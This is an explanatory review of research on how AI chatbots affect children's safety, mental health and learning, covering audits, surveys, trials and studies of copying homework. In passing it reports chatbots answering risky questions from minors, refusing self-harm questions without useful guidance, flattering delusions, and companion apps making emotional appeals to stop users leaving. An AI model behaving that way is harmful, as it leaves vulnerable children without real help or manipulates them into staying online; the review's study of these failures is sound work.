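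For *We evaluated the AI apps kids use*, KORA, a project that tests AI for child safety, used 11 apps on default settings the way a 10- or 15-year-old would. None earned an A, one earned a B, and the lowest grade was an E. KORA held four conversations per app for each of 26 risks. That is enough to grade an app roughly overall, but too few to judge it on any one risk, because an app that fails half the time would still pass all four conversations one time in 16.

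KORA has also tested 32 models without their apps. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that the average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. However, Oxford CCAI's *How an EMBER Machine looks like for Children* points out that KORA marks a model down for directly answering a schoolwork question. It's reasonable to want chatbots to make children think, but because the overall failure rate includes these answers, it shouldn't be read as a rate of dangerous replies.

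In July 2026, Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) gave Google's AI search features its lowest rating, "Unacceptable Risk". According to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026), the features gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence, treated forum posts as comparable to medical sources, and offered instructions for making deepfakes that could be used for bullying. Parents and schools can't turn the features off. The institute that did the assessment takes money from some of the companies whose products it tests, but says it keeps full editorial control.

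There is much less evidence about AI toys. The closest test is Cohere Labs Community's *Talking to a 4-Year-Old*, which tested small language models as companions for a four-year-old. When the child talked about a skirt, the three larger models asked for more details about it, which the testers counted as a privacy failure. The smallest model passed because it was less likely to ask follow-up questions. A finished toy might have filters that the test left out, or additional faults.

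### What experts think a good reply looks like

Some audits count any refusal as a safe reply. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test in which a chatbot should decline to answer a question about what happens if someone drinks too much at a party. A teenager might have an urgent reason to ask that.

The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other professionals who work with vulnerable young people. Each professional saw two or three invented messages from a child, based on real cases of harm, and two chatbots' replies to every message. Many thought a bare refusal could leave a child worse off. One said that for someone who has always felt alone, a refusal reinforces the idea that "you can never reach out for any type of support".

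Agreeing to help could be just as bad. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot suggested gifts. In another, a child who had failed a test asked about high bridges. Both questions look harmless if the chatbot ignores the age gap and the failed test.

The professionals preferred replies that recognised the danger, asked a question or two before giving advice, and directed the child to a person who could help, with the most useful contact first. They also wanted short replies, because a child may stop reading after the first paragraph. Even accurate information could put a child off seeking help. One professional expected that a girl who thinks of an older man as her boyfriend would never call a hotline with "sexual assault" in its name.

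Telling a child to talk to their parents can be bad advice, since a parent may be the problem. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might have been causing the harm. About a quarter directed the child to a parent or relative without qualification, and only 31% explicitly suggested an adult who wasn't involved. The researchers also found that 83.8% of replies about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance, most of which could have passed an audit that counts refusal as a success.

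Some of the professionals wanted chatbots to recommend local clinics, while others worried about children telling a company where they live. The group judged single replies from mid-2025, not long conversations. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, support the group's main objection to refusal. They argue that refusals and crisis referrals may protect developers while failing to meet adolescents' immediate needs, and that chatbots should connect adolescents to proven forms of help.

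### From bad replies to affected children

Audits can't measure how often real children send the messages that chatbots handle badly. If a share q of a child's messages are as risky as those in an audit, and the chatbot fails on a share f of them, the chance of at least one bad reply in n messages is roughly 1 − (1 − q × f)ⁿ. If one message in 1,000 is that risky and the chatbot fails on a quarter of those, a child who sends 24 messages has a 0.6% chance of getting a bad reply, while one who sends 2,000 has a 39% chance. The same audit result could therefore be consistent with a survey in which very few or very many children report a problem.

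Children vary widely in how much they use AI apps. In the keystroke data that Maheux and colleagues analysed, the median child used them on four days in nine months, while a few children used them on more than 200 days. The median day of use of one app involved six messages.

The same data give a rough idea of what children ask about. Each of the 42,355 records contains everything one child typed into one app in a day. Of these records, 62% involved using the app as a tool, such as for homework or making pictures, and 15% involved violence. The 15% is a share of records, not children, and heavy users contributed far more records than others. It can also include harmless content, such as a sword fight in a story. The children's parents had chosen to install monitoring software, so the children's use may not be typical. The software didn't record the chatbots' replies, so these data can't show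 how many of the violent or distressed messages got a bad reply.

Audits also don't measure what children do after reading a reply. A real girl might stay in her bedroom for a month because a chatbot called the plan brave, or she might forget about it, but an audit with a simulated girl can't show which. Most adults in the British trial said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, but the trial included no children. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that tests of safeguards often measure technical performance instead of protection from harm. A survey could better measure harm by asking teens who report encouragement to self-harm what the chatbot wrote and what they did next, and by asking permission to read the conversation.

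## Does chatbot use make young people's mental health worse?

Young people who confide in chatbots are, on average, more distressed than those who don't, but nobody has shown how much of that distress, if any, the chatbots cause. The studies best suited to testing this have mostly involved adults, and they suggest that the average effect over weeks or months is small. They provide much less evidence about the few teenagers for whom the effect might be severe.

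### Distress among young people who confide in chatbots

The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* describes the largest of the recent surveys, in which 39,761 Canadian students in grades 4 to 12 (roughly ages 9 to 18) filled in anonymous questionnaires at school between May 2025 and March 2026. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or relationships. Of these, 57.7% met the researchers' criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others.

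The same figures also imply that about 35% of students with serious emotional problems had sought support from a chatbot, compared with 14% of students without such problems. Stated this way, the finding seems to be about which students look for help.

The researchers then adjusted for demographics, loneliness, whether students felt they mattered to other people, and how much they used AI for schoolwork. Serious problems were about twice as common among students who sought support from AI before the adjustment, and 26% more common after it. So other differences between the students account for most of the gap.

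The 26% figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of chatbots' effect. If a girl's parents are divorcing, that might explain both her low mood and her late-night conversations with ChatGPT, and a study that didn't account for divorce would overestimate the chatbot's effect. But if confiding in a chatbot makes her lonelier, and loneliness makes her depressed, adjusting for loneliness removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the analysis, doesn't claim that AI causes the problems. She suggests that using it this way may be a sign that a young person needs more human support.

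The Jed Foundation (2026) surveyed more than 5,500 students from 21 American schools and school districts between October 2025 and April 2026. Nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, and more than one in ten had talked to it for companionship. Students who used it for companionship, emotional support or advice had poorer mental health, felt lonelier, and more often had a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

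The foundation put the suicide finding in the headline of its October announcement, *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026). But a history of suicidal thoughts can predate chatbot use. A 16-year-old who considered suicide at 12 would count, even if she first used ChatGPT at 15. The schools were also all in the foundation's own programmes, so their students may not be typical. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, says in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that it is unclear whether AI contributes to poor mental health or students already in distress turn to AI.

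In the Common Sense Media census, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least sometimes, compared with 33% of those who rarely or never used it. These figures cover all kinds of AI, not only chatbots. Children also use chatbots more as they get older, so if 16-year-olds are lonelier than 9-year-olds, age would explain some of the difference.

### Why the purpose of use matters

The link with distress depends heavily on what people use chatbots for. Nagata and colleagues describe a study of Chinese college students in which the more depressed students used conversational AI more for companionship but not more for learning. In another study, young adults who used AI for social and emotional support were more depressed and anxious than others, while those who used it for learning and exploration were less depressed, anxious and lonely. Using AI for support was linked to loneliness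 among the young men in that study but not the young women.

If time with a chatbot were harmful in itself, using one for homework help should also be associated with distress. The absence of that link is evidence against treating every hour of use as equally risky.

The correlation is much weaker evidence that emotional conversations cause the harm. People who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't, even if the painkillers work. Similarly, students who use AI to learn may have been doing well already. Both studies measured everything only once, and neither was about children.

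The effect may also depend on what other support a young person has. *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, The Jed Foundation's study with the research company Surgo Health, reports that young people often felt better shortly after using AI, but this relief did not consistently lead to good experiences over time. Neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI replaced care than when it was one of several sources of support. This fits the theory that chatbots displace better help, but teenagers who use a chatbot instead of a therapist often have no therapist to see, and might have done badly without the chatbot too.

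### Psychosis risk

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. Sycophancy is a worry because a chatbot that agrees with everything might agree with a delusion. The worry is greater for young users because the early signs of schizophrenia and related disorders often appear in adolescence or early adulthood.

Nagata and colleagues cite a survey of 1,003 young adults in which those at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively. (If 20% of low-risk people used AI intensively, twice the odds would mean that 33% of high-risk people did, not 40%.) High-risk participants were also more likely to have had conversations with AI that involved paranoid, grandiose or conspiratorial ideas they already held. The researchers surveyed people only once, so the result may simply mean that people prone to such ideas talk about them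 with anyone, including chatbots.

A review of documented cases, which Nagata and colleagues also cite, suggests several ways a chatbot might be involved. It could set off new symptoms after intense use, strengthen early ones, or help someone develop a delusional story over many exchanges. It could also become the subject of the delusion, as when a user believes the chatbot is conscious or is persecuting them. Only the first of these would mean the chatbot had made someone psychotic who might not otherwise have been. The others might still turn a manageable illness into a dangerous one.

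Nagata and colleagues think chatbots are more likely to shape or amplify psychotic experiences than to cause them directly. That seems reasonable, but it rests mostly on case reports, theory and one-off surveys, so the conclusion could easily change.

### Studies that follow people over time

The best-known longitudinal evidence on teenagers is still the Chinese study that sceptics cite, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. Nagata and colleagues add that distressed adolescents were more likely to want escape or social connection from AI, and that these motives were in turn associated with dependence. The study's main flaw is that its data are old, dating from 2022.

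Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary findings from newer data suggest the link could go both ways: children with worse mental health seek out AI, and using it may then make their problems worse. Her team studied middle-school students in one state but had not published the work by the end of October 2026. The findings are weak evidence until other researchers can check the size of the effect and how the team ruled out other explanations.

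#### A year with Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adults who used Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Both times, they combined answers about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, belonging and social support into a measure of well-being.

The evidence is weaker than implied by the paper's subtitle, which states that sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being". After the researchers accounted for initial well-being and later chatbot use, people's initial use had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later. The negative link was indirect. People who used Character.AI intensively at the start tended to still do so at the second survey a year later, when intensive users also had lower well-being. A man who lost his job between the surveys, became unhappy and started spending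 his evenings on Character.AI would contribute to the same pattern.

The link was also very small. For each extra standard deviation of use at the start, well-being a year later was 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower through this route.

Zhang and colleagues argue that chatbots displace human company. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and this accounted for much of the link between chatbot use and well-being. But the team asked about time with others only in the second survey, so it couldn't check whether that time had fallen.

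The study also lost almost 63% of its participants, mostly because about 60% of the original group had stopped using the website through which the team recruited them. But those who came back had been less happy at the start and had used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can recover what happened to the missing people. Some may have found a partner and deleted the app, and others may have become too ill to answer surveys.

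Despite these problems, one useful result is that people who used Character.AI intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for whether companionship had initially been their main reason for using it. If the same is true of teenagers, those who start by using a chatbot for homework may end up confiding in it, and a survey that sorts children by purpose would record only one stage of this change.

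#### Changes in what Replika users write

Another way to follow people is to read what they post online. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep". They compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after he or she first posted in a Replika forum. They did the same for similar people who used other chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all. The estimated effect is the difference between two changes:

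(after − before, for Replika users) − (after − before, for the comparison group)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general rise in gloomy posts. By this measure, Replika users wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. They also wrote more about grief and about other people, which could be a good sign if they had previously kept these things to themselves.

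The method is less reliable when an event affects only one group. People don't join a Replika forum at random moments, and someone who joins after a divorce may have a bad year with or without Replika. The researchers also looked for users in posts from January 2023 onwards, and the company removed erotic role-play from Replika that February. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes research showing that users' Reddit posts became sadder after the change and that some people mourned a lost companion. Some of the distress may therefore have come from losing a companion rather than from having one. That would still be a harm, but a company could avoid much of it by changing its product more carefully.

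#### Frequent AI use and depression in adults

Among American adults in general, the link between AI use and depression seems to fade when researchers follow people over time. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a one-off survey of 20,847 people, found modestly more depressive symptoms among daily AI users. The link was strongest among people aged 45 to 64. In that group, daily users had 50% higher odds of at least moderate depression.

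*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, by the psychiatrist Roy Perlis and colleagues, compared later depression symptoms in adults who used AI at least several times a week with those in other adults. An emulated trial uses ordinary survey data but weights people so that users and non-users start out alike on everything the researchers measured. The study began with 19,099 adults, of whom 3,109 answered a later survey. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the frequent users ended up 0.18 points better off than the others. Chance could easily explain that difference, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 points better to 0.59 points worse.

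That is evidence against a large average effect, although five-sixths of the participants never returned. It doesn't rule out a small one. If the standard deviation of scores between people was about 6 points, which is plausible for American adults, 0.59 points is about a tenth of a standard deviation. In the earlier illustration of a billion users, a shift of that size in everyone made the high-risk group a quarter larger.

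### Randomised trials

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to text with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly overall in loneliness, social health or relationships.

The trial was small. If it had about 90 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, which would be a surprisingly large effect for ten minutes of chat a day. It would probably have missed a moderate harm or benefit.

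Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who most wanted company tended to see Replika as more human, and that those who saw it as more human reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. That impact could be good or bad, because the researchers measured only how far each answer was from neutral. They also couldn't randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed to each person, so this part of the study is no stronger than an ordinary survey.

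A four-week trial of ChatGPT by Fang and colleagues (2025) was much larger, with 981 adults. It compared voice with text, and personal conversations with other kinds. Participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But they chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. The trial also had no group without AI, as De Freitas points out, so it can show whether one kind of conversation is better than another, but not whether people would have been better off with none.

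Some experiments show clear benefits over short periods. De Freitas reports that his own team found companion chatbots relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a stranger, and better than watching YouTube or writing a journal. The relief returned with each use over a week, but it didn't build up. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had the advantage of having briefly met in person. A chatbot might therefore help a teenager who has nobody to text but be a worse choice for one who would otherwise have texted a classmate.

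#### Two weeks without AI

The most informative trial so far is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 (apparently in standard deviations). They also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising.

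Most of these people had not been using ChatGPT for company, and 84.4% used it most often for productivity. Some said that, without AI, they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to it.

This makes the surveys about learning less reassuring. A boy who asks ChatGPT to explain fractions instead of asking the girl at the next desk may learn just as much but end up with one fewer friend. This effect would be hard to detect in a survey if children who use AI to learn are happier to begin with.

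The trial has weaknesses too. Participants knew they had given up AI and may have made a special effort to be sociable, as people often do when they give up their phones. The statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.03). Oddly, the difference had grown to 0.16 two weeks after participants could use AI again. They may have kept their new habits, or the growth may be noise. Still, unlike the surveys, the trial used random assignment, which rules out the explanation that lonely people simply use AI more.

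Zhao and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict the emulated trial, because loneliness is different from depression and an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would have been too small for Perlis's team to detect reliably. It's uncertain how far either result applies to a 14-year-old. School gives teenagers company every day whether or not they seek it, which might protect them, but they are also still learning how to make friends. A two-week break from AI would be fairly easy to test on teenagers, since nobody would have to give a child a product that might be harmful.

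### How distress and chatbot use could feed each other

Evidence that distress leads to chatbot use doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. Suppose 300 of 1,000 teenagers are distressed. Half of them start confiding in a chatbot, and so do 15% of the other 700, which makes 255 users. The table shows what a survey would find some months later if the chatbot had no effect, harmed users or helped them. All the numbers are invented.

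| Effect of the chatbot | Distressed users | Distressed non-users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 of 255 (59%) | 150 of 745 (20%) |
| Makes 10 contented users distressed | 160 of 255 (63%) | 150 of 745 (20%) |
| Relieves 15 distressed users | 135 of 255 (53%) | 150 of 745 (20%) |

In every row, users are far more distressed than non-users. Even when the chatbot does harm, most of the gap exists because people who were already distressed were more likely to use it. A researcher who saw only one row couldn't tell whether the chatbot did harm.

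Over time, the two directions can form a loop. Say that each unit of extra distress leads a teenager to use a chatbot d units more, and that each unit of extra use adds b units of distress. An initial upset of size 1 then grows to

1 + bd + (bd)² + … = 1 / (1 − bd)

as long as bd is between 0 and 1. If d is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the upset grows by only 3%. Researchers who studied teenagers like this would easily find that distress predicts use, and might well miss the effect of use on distress. The Chinese study's results would look much the same whether b was zero or merely very small.

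If a teenager turns to the chatbot after every setback and it confirms her worst fears, d and b might both be 0.8, and the same upset would grow to 2.8 times its original size. If the chatbot calms her down instead, b is negative and the upset shrinks. A population could include all three kinds of teenager, and the average effect would not describe any of them.

### What an average can hide

In a trial with 500 people in each group, if the chatbot made five people much worse, by two standard deviations each, their group's average would worsen by only 0.02 standard deviations. A trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.18 or more, so it would miss the harm. If the other 495 people each felt better by just 0.03, the average would improve, and the researchers might report a slight benefit.

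Another problem is that trials may require little chatbot use. Guingrich and Graziano's participants had to talk to Replika for at least three and a half hours over three weeks. Adam Raine's parents allege that he used ChatGPT for longer than that each day, on average. Trials also tend to attract people well enough to take part, and those who deteriorate may stop answering questions.

Perlis's team looked for groups of people whom AI affected differently and found no significant evidence of any. But a search among about 3,000 people is unlikely to find a harm that affects one in a thousand. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, the researchers caution that people who have existing psychiatric conditions or are socially isolated could still be at risk. Similarly, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review,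 reports that dependence and the displacement of human company are documented in some groups of users, but that nobody has measured how much of either chatbots cause in the population as a whole.

Researchers could learn more from the trials they already run if they also counted how many people in each group got much worse, as researchers did in the British trial of GPT-4o. This wouldn't reveal the rarest harms, but it would keep small benefits to many people from hiding serious harm to a few.

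### Teenagers' accounts of relying on chatbots too much

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a Drexel University study, draws on 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that teenagers seemed to have written. The team found these by screening 895,600 posts from 260 communities. The teenagers' posts describe comfort, a feeling of being understood, and chances to explore an identity or rehearse a difficult conversation. They also describe neglected schoolwork, AI companions that replaced friends, and distress when the service went down or the character changed.

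These accounts can't show how common such problems are, because the team searched for words that suggested attachment, distress or overuse, then used a language model to pick out quotations about dependence and difficulty stopping. The team also used a language model to guess which writers were teenagers, from clues such as mentions of teachers or exams. When the team checked 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model had labelled as relevant to teens were relevant, but the model had missed about a quarter of the relevant posts.

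The accounts also describe harms that most mood questionnaires don't measure. Many users felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew their companion was artificial. De Freitas suggests the guilt arises because people seek comfort from those they are attached to, but also feel a duty to look after anyone who seems to need them. He cites an audit of five companion platforms, all of which made emotional appeals when users tried to leave, such as claiming to exist only for the user. A 13-year-old might stay online because leaving feels unkind, even if she no longer enjoys the conversation.

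Preferring a chatbot to a person isn't always emotional reliance. De Freitas also cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teens, in which about a third had chosen an AI companion over a person for an important conversation. A girl who would rather ask a chatbot than her father about period pain may be making a sensible choice. Nagata and colleagues cite more worrying signs from qualitative studies of adolescents and young adults: distress when they can't use the chatbot, a need to use it more and more, lost sleep, and failed attempts to cut down. These signs may not show up in a depression score, which could stay the same all year for a boy who deletes an app every Sunday and reinstalls it by Tuesday.

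## Does relying on chatbots harm children's learning?

Children also rely on chatbots for schoolwork, and the evidence on how this affects them is better than the evidence on mental health, because some of the best studies involve school pupils. Students who let a chatbot do their work tend to learn less, though how much less is much less certain. Those who use it for hints and explanations usually do about as well as they would without it, and sometimes better.

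### What a student misses by handing over the work

Homework is useful because the student has to remember a method, decide whether it fits, and notice when it goes wrong. A chatbot can provide the answer without the student doing any of this, so the student finishes the task without building the skill.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts using a calculator with pasting a word problem into a chatbot and copying out the answer. A child with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply, while the chatbot does the reasoning as well as the arithmetic.

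Students may also become less persistent. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as maths and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI help, but once they lost it, they did worse than those who had never had it and gave up more often. Liu suggests that getting instant answers teaches people to expect them. However, the participants weren't schoolchildren.

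### The experiment in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with school pupils. In autumn 2023, the researchers divided nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school into three groups for maths practice. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students were in grades 9 to 11 and had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the term's maths. They later took an exam without help.

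| Group | Help during practice | Practice score, compared with control group | Exam score, compared with control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Textbook and notes | – | – |
| GPT Base | A chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | A chatbot that gave hints, with input from teachers, instead of answers | 127% higher | About the same |

The tutor version prevented most of the harm, but it didn't improve learning. Students who had practised on their own matched the tutored students on the exam, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Common Sense Media has described the tutor as leading to better grades and retention, but it improved only grades during practice. So even with a well-designed chatbot, a teacher can't judge what students have learned from work they did with its help.

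The 17% loss is smaller than it sounds, though still substantial for four lessons. On the exam, the tutor group scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than the ordinary ChatGPT group and about the same as the control group, so ordinary ChatGPT must have lowered scores by roughly that much. This would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 43rd percentile.

### Do newer experiments agree?

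The most careful recent trial seems to contradict the Turkish one. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let about half, chosen at random, use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that group scored 63.5% and the others 56.3%, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later the gain was 0.21, though chance could more easily explain that result (p = 0.07).

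Part of the immediate gain may have come from cheating on the first test, which was more common in the AI group. When Contractor and Reyes excluded students who admitted cheating, the gain fell to 0.15. Nobody seems to have cheated on the second test.

How students used AI seems to explain much of the difference between the trials. Most of those who used it did so at least partly to get explanations. Only about six had it do the work, and their essays were rated far above the control group's at first, but slightly below a week later, when they had to write without AI. With so few students, this comparison is weak by itself. But Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards better ways of using the same AI tool, and in four of them, including the Turkish one, this raised later test scores.

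They also pooled 14 other trials of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of those trials tested specially designed tutors, so the average doesn't show what happens when a 14-year-old uses ChatGPT at home. Their own trial is limited in a similar way, because its students had a fixed period for learning and little else to do during it, whereas a teenager with homework can use AI to finish early.

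Other new findings are just as mixed. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one study in which a little maths practice with AI seemed to help struggling middle-school pupils, and another in which an AI assistant made college students less engaged and lowered their grades. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Stanford AI Hub for Education, 2026) counted 52 studies that could show cause and effect, up from 20 in the Hub's March review. Five of the new studies tested AI tools for pupils in American schools, which none of the earlier ones had done.

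### Two and a half years in a Chinese county

Trials rarely last long enough to show what happens when students use AI however they like for years. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied this in a county in central China, using school records and a survey of 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12. By June 2025, about 80% of the students had started using AI. For each student who started, the researchers compared the change in results afterwards with the change over the same months among students who never used AI.

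Six months after they started using AI, students scored 18% higher on homework and finished each assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college entrance exam.

The losses were mostly among students who appeared to be copying. After more than five months of use, 81% of AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest non-users. The rest took as long as non-users and did about as well as them in exams. Strömberg and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that spending more time on homework would prevent the losses, since the slower AI users may also have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI.

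The size of the effect is hard to believe. A 20% fall equalled 1.4 standard deviations in students' average scores, enough to take someone from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues say their result resembles the Turkish one, because 20% is close to 17%. In standard deviations, though, the loss in maths was 0.84, more than four times as large as in Turkey. Longer use could explain some of the difference. But students saved only about 5–6% of their weekly study time on homework, so they must have lost something else as well. They may also have copied other schoolwork, or followed less in class because they had skipped the practice.

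In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls the effect "extraordinarily large" and suggests another possible cause. Many Chinese parents move away for work, and their absence might lead a child both to start using AI and to do worse at school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five non-users ever had a fall of more than 20% over six months, so family troubles could explain a little of the drop but not most of it. The study also relies on students' own reports of when they started using AI. Until researchers find something similar elsewhere, the direction of the result is safer to trust than its size.

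Entrance-exam scores were about 5–7% lower across all AI users, most of whom had started recently. The larger falls of 24% and 18% apply only to students who had used AI for two years or more, but *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay in the newsletter buildcognitiveresonance, presents them as falls in overall student performance. The effect of five months' use shrank from around 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers were adapting.

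### Problems that are easy to paste

Rismanchian and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour in the United States, in ten years of records from the online maths program ALEKS. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving things around on the screen. If students were getting faster at maths, they should have sped up on both kinds of problem.

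In the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, high-school students' time on word problems fell by 31% compared with graph problems. In middle school it fell by 9%, and in Grade 5 (ages 10 to 11) there was no detectable change. This is mildly reassuring about younger children, but the data end in 2025, and younger children's use of chatbots may have grown since.

The researchers also looked at a test that places new college students in maths courses. When the test was supervised, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% compared with graph problems, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. When it was unsupervised, the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain unless students were using AI during the test.

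The estimate of the loss is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 2% to 44%. The researchers also couldn't see who used AI, and the students whose study time they measured weren't the ones who took the placement test. Four of the five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS.

### What American teens say, and what it can't show

Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026, and 70% said they used AI for schoolwork. Of these, 63% got answers from it in at least one of three ways: 35% corrected or improved the answer, 31% reworded it, and 25% used it unchanged. More (77%) used AI for help without getting the answer, such as finding ideas or checking finished work.

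The organisation said in its press release that teens were "handing off critical thinking". That is a fair description of teens who copy a chatbot's answers, but less fair of those who find and fix its mistakes. The survey also didn't measure how often teens did each thing, so a teen who copied one answer counts the same as one who copies every day.

Some teens may not have admitted to copying. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it.

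Two-thirds of the teens who used AI for schoolwork said it helped them understand the work, while 39% felt they were missing out on learning. Both could be true of the same teenager, who might use AI well in biology and badly in history. But students can't always tell when they have learned less. According to Strömberg and colleagues, the Turkish students who did worse after using ChatGPT didn't think they had.

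In the Common Sense Media census, 16% of children who used AI for homework struggled to start or finish homework without it, as did 28% of those who used it for homework every day. Daily use might weaken children's skills, or children who already struggle may use AI more often. For example, a child who never understood fractions has a good reason to open ChatGPT every evening, and would struggle without ChatGPT even if they had never used it.

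The Chinese study avoids much of this problem because its AI users and non-users had very similar exam scores beforehand. The strongest students were slightly more likely than the weakest to start using AI, and they lost 24%, compared with 16% for the weakest third. If that is true elsewhere, asking children whether they struggle would miss many of those affected, who may be former high achievers with excellent homework marks.

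One finding from China is that exam scores fell by 5% among students who used AI for up to an hour a week and by 30% among those who used it for five hours or more. As with the census, the cause is unclear. Heavy use may have caused the larger fall, but students who were already falling behind may have turned to AI more.

### AI tutoring for pupils who have no tutor

The best argument for chatbots in education is that individual tutoring works well and few families can afford it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in which Google and the maths platform Eedi gave 165 pupils at five British secondary schools help by text chat. Pupils tutored by Google's LearnLM model then solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors.

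However, expert tutors checked each of the model's messages and rewrote any they weren't satisfied with. This arrangement could let one tutor help more pupils, but it is very different from leaving a child alone with a chatbot.

Demombynes cites a study of AI tutoring in Nigeria that found a gain of 0.31 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes describe what appears to be the same programme, in which teachers guided students' use of Microsoft Copilot in after-school English classes. Some of the gain may have come from the teachers and the extra lessons, but the results still suggest that ordinary AI can be useful in a well-run class.

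At home, children mostly use general-purpose chatbots rather than AI tutors. In Common Sense Media's survey, 68% of teens who used AI for schoolwork used tools such as ChatGPT, and only 14% used AI tutors. Strömberg and colleagues report that tutoring tools are often free or cheap in China too, but that most students prefer quick answers.

A general-purpose chatbot can still be useful to a child with nobody to ask, for example by clearly explaining an equation when her parents can't. Disabled pupils may benefit in other ways. Among teens with a formal plan for special educational support, 44% had adapted an AI tool to their needs, for example to read text aloud or take notes. A ban intended to stop copying could also prevent these uses.

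### A loss too small for any teacher to see

Suppose chatbots lowered every pupil's attainment by a tenth of a standard deviation, about half the loss in the Turkish experiment. In a class of 25, the average often changes by more than a quarter of a standard deviation from one year to the next by chance alone, so no teacher could notice the drop, even though it would push more pupils across the country below any pass mark. National tests of tens of thousands of pupils could detect the drop, but they couldn't show whether chatbots, phones or something else had caused it.

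Even the very large losses in China were easy to overlook. AI users' homework marks were going up, and each teacher usually saw a student's results in only one subject, where falls of that size were fairly common among students who didn't use AI. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the county's average exam score by only 3.4% by June 2024, because few students had started using it, and by 9.9% a year later.

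Nobody yet knows whether such losses last into adulthood. Even two and a half years, which is long for a study of chatbots, is a short part of a child's education, and students might catch up once they need a skill. Some skills may also matter less in future, as long division did after calculators. Schools could check whether students are losing skills by giving similar supervised tests every year and comparing the results with homework marks. If homework marks keep rising while test scores fall, students are probably giving chatbots work they need to do themselves.

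## How large is the sexual harm to children from AI systems?

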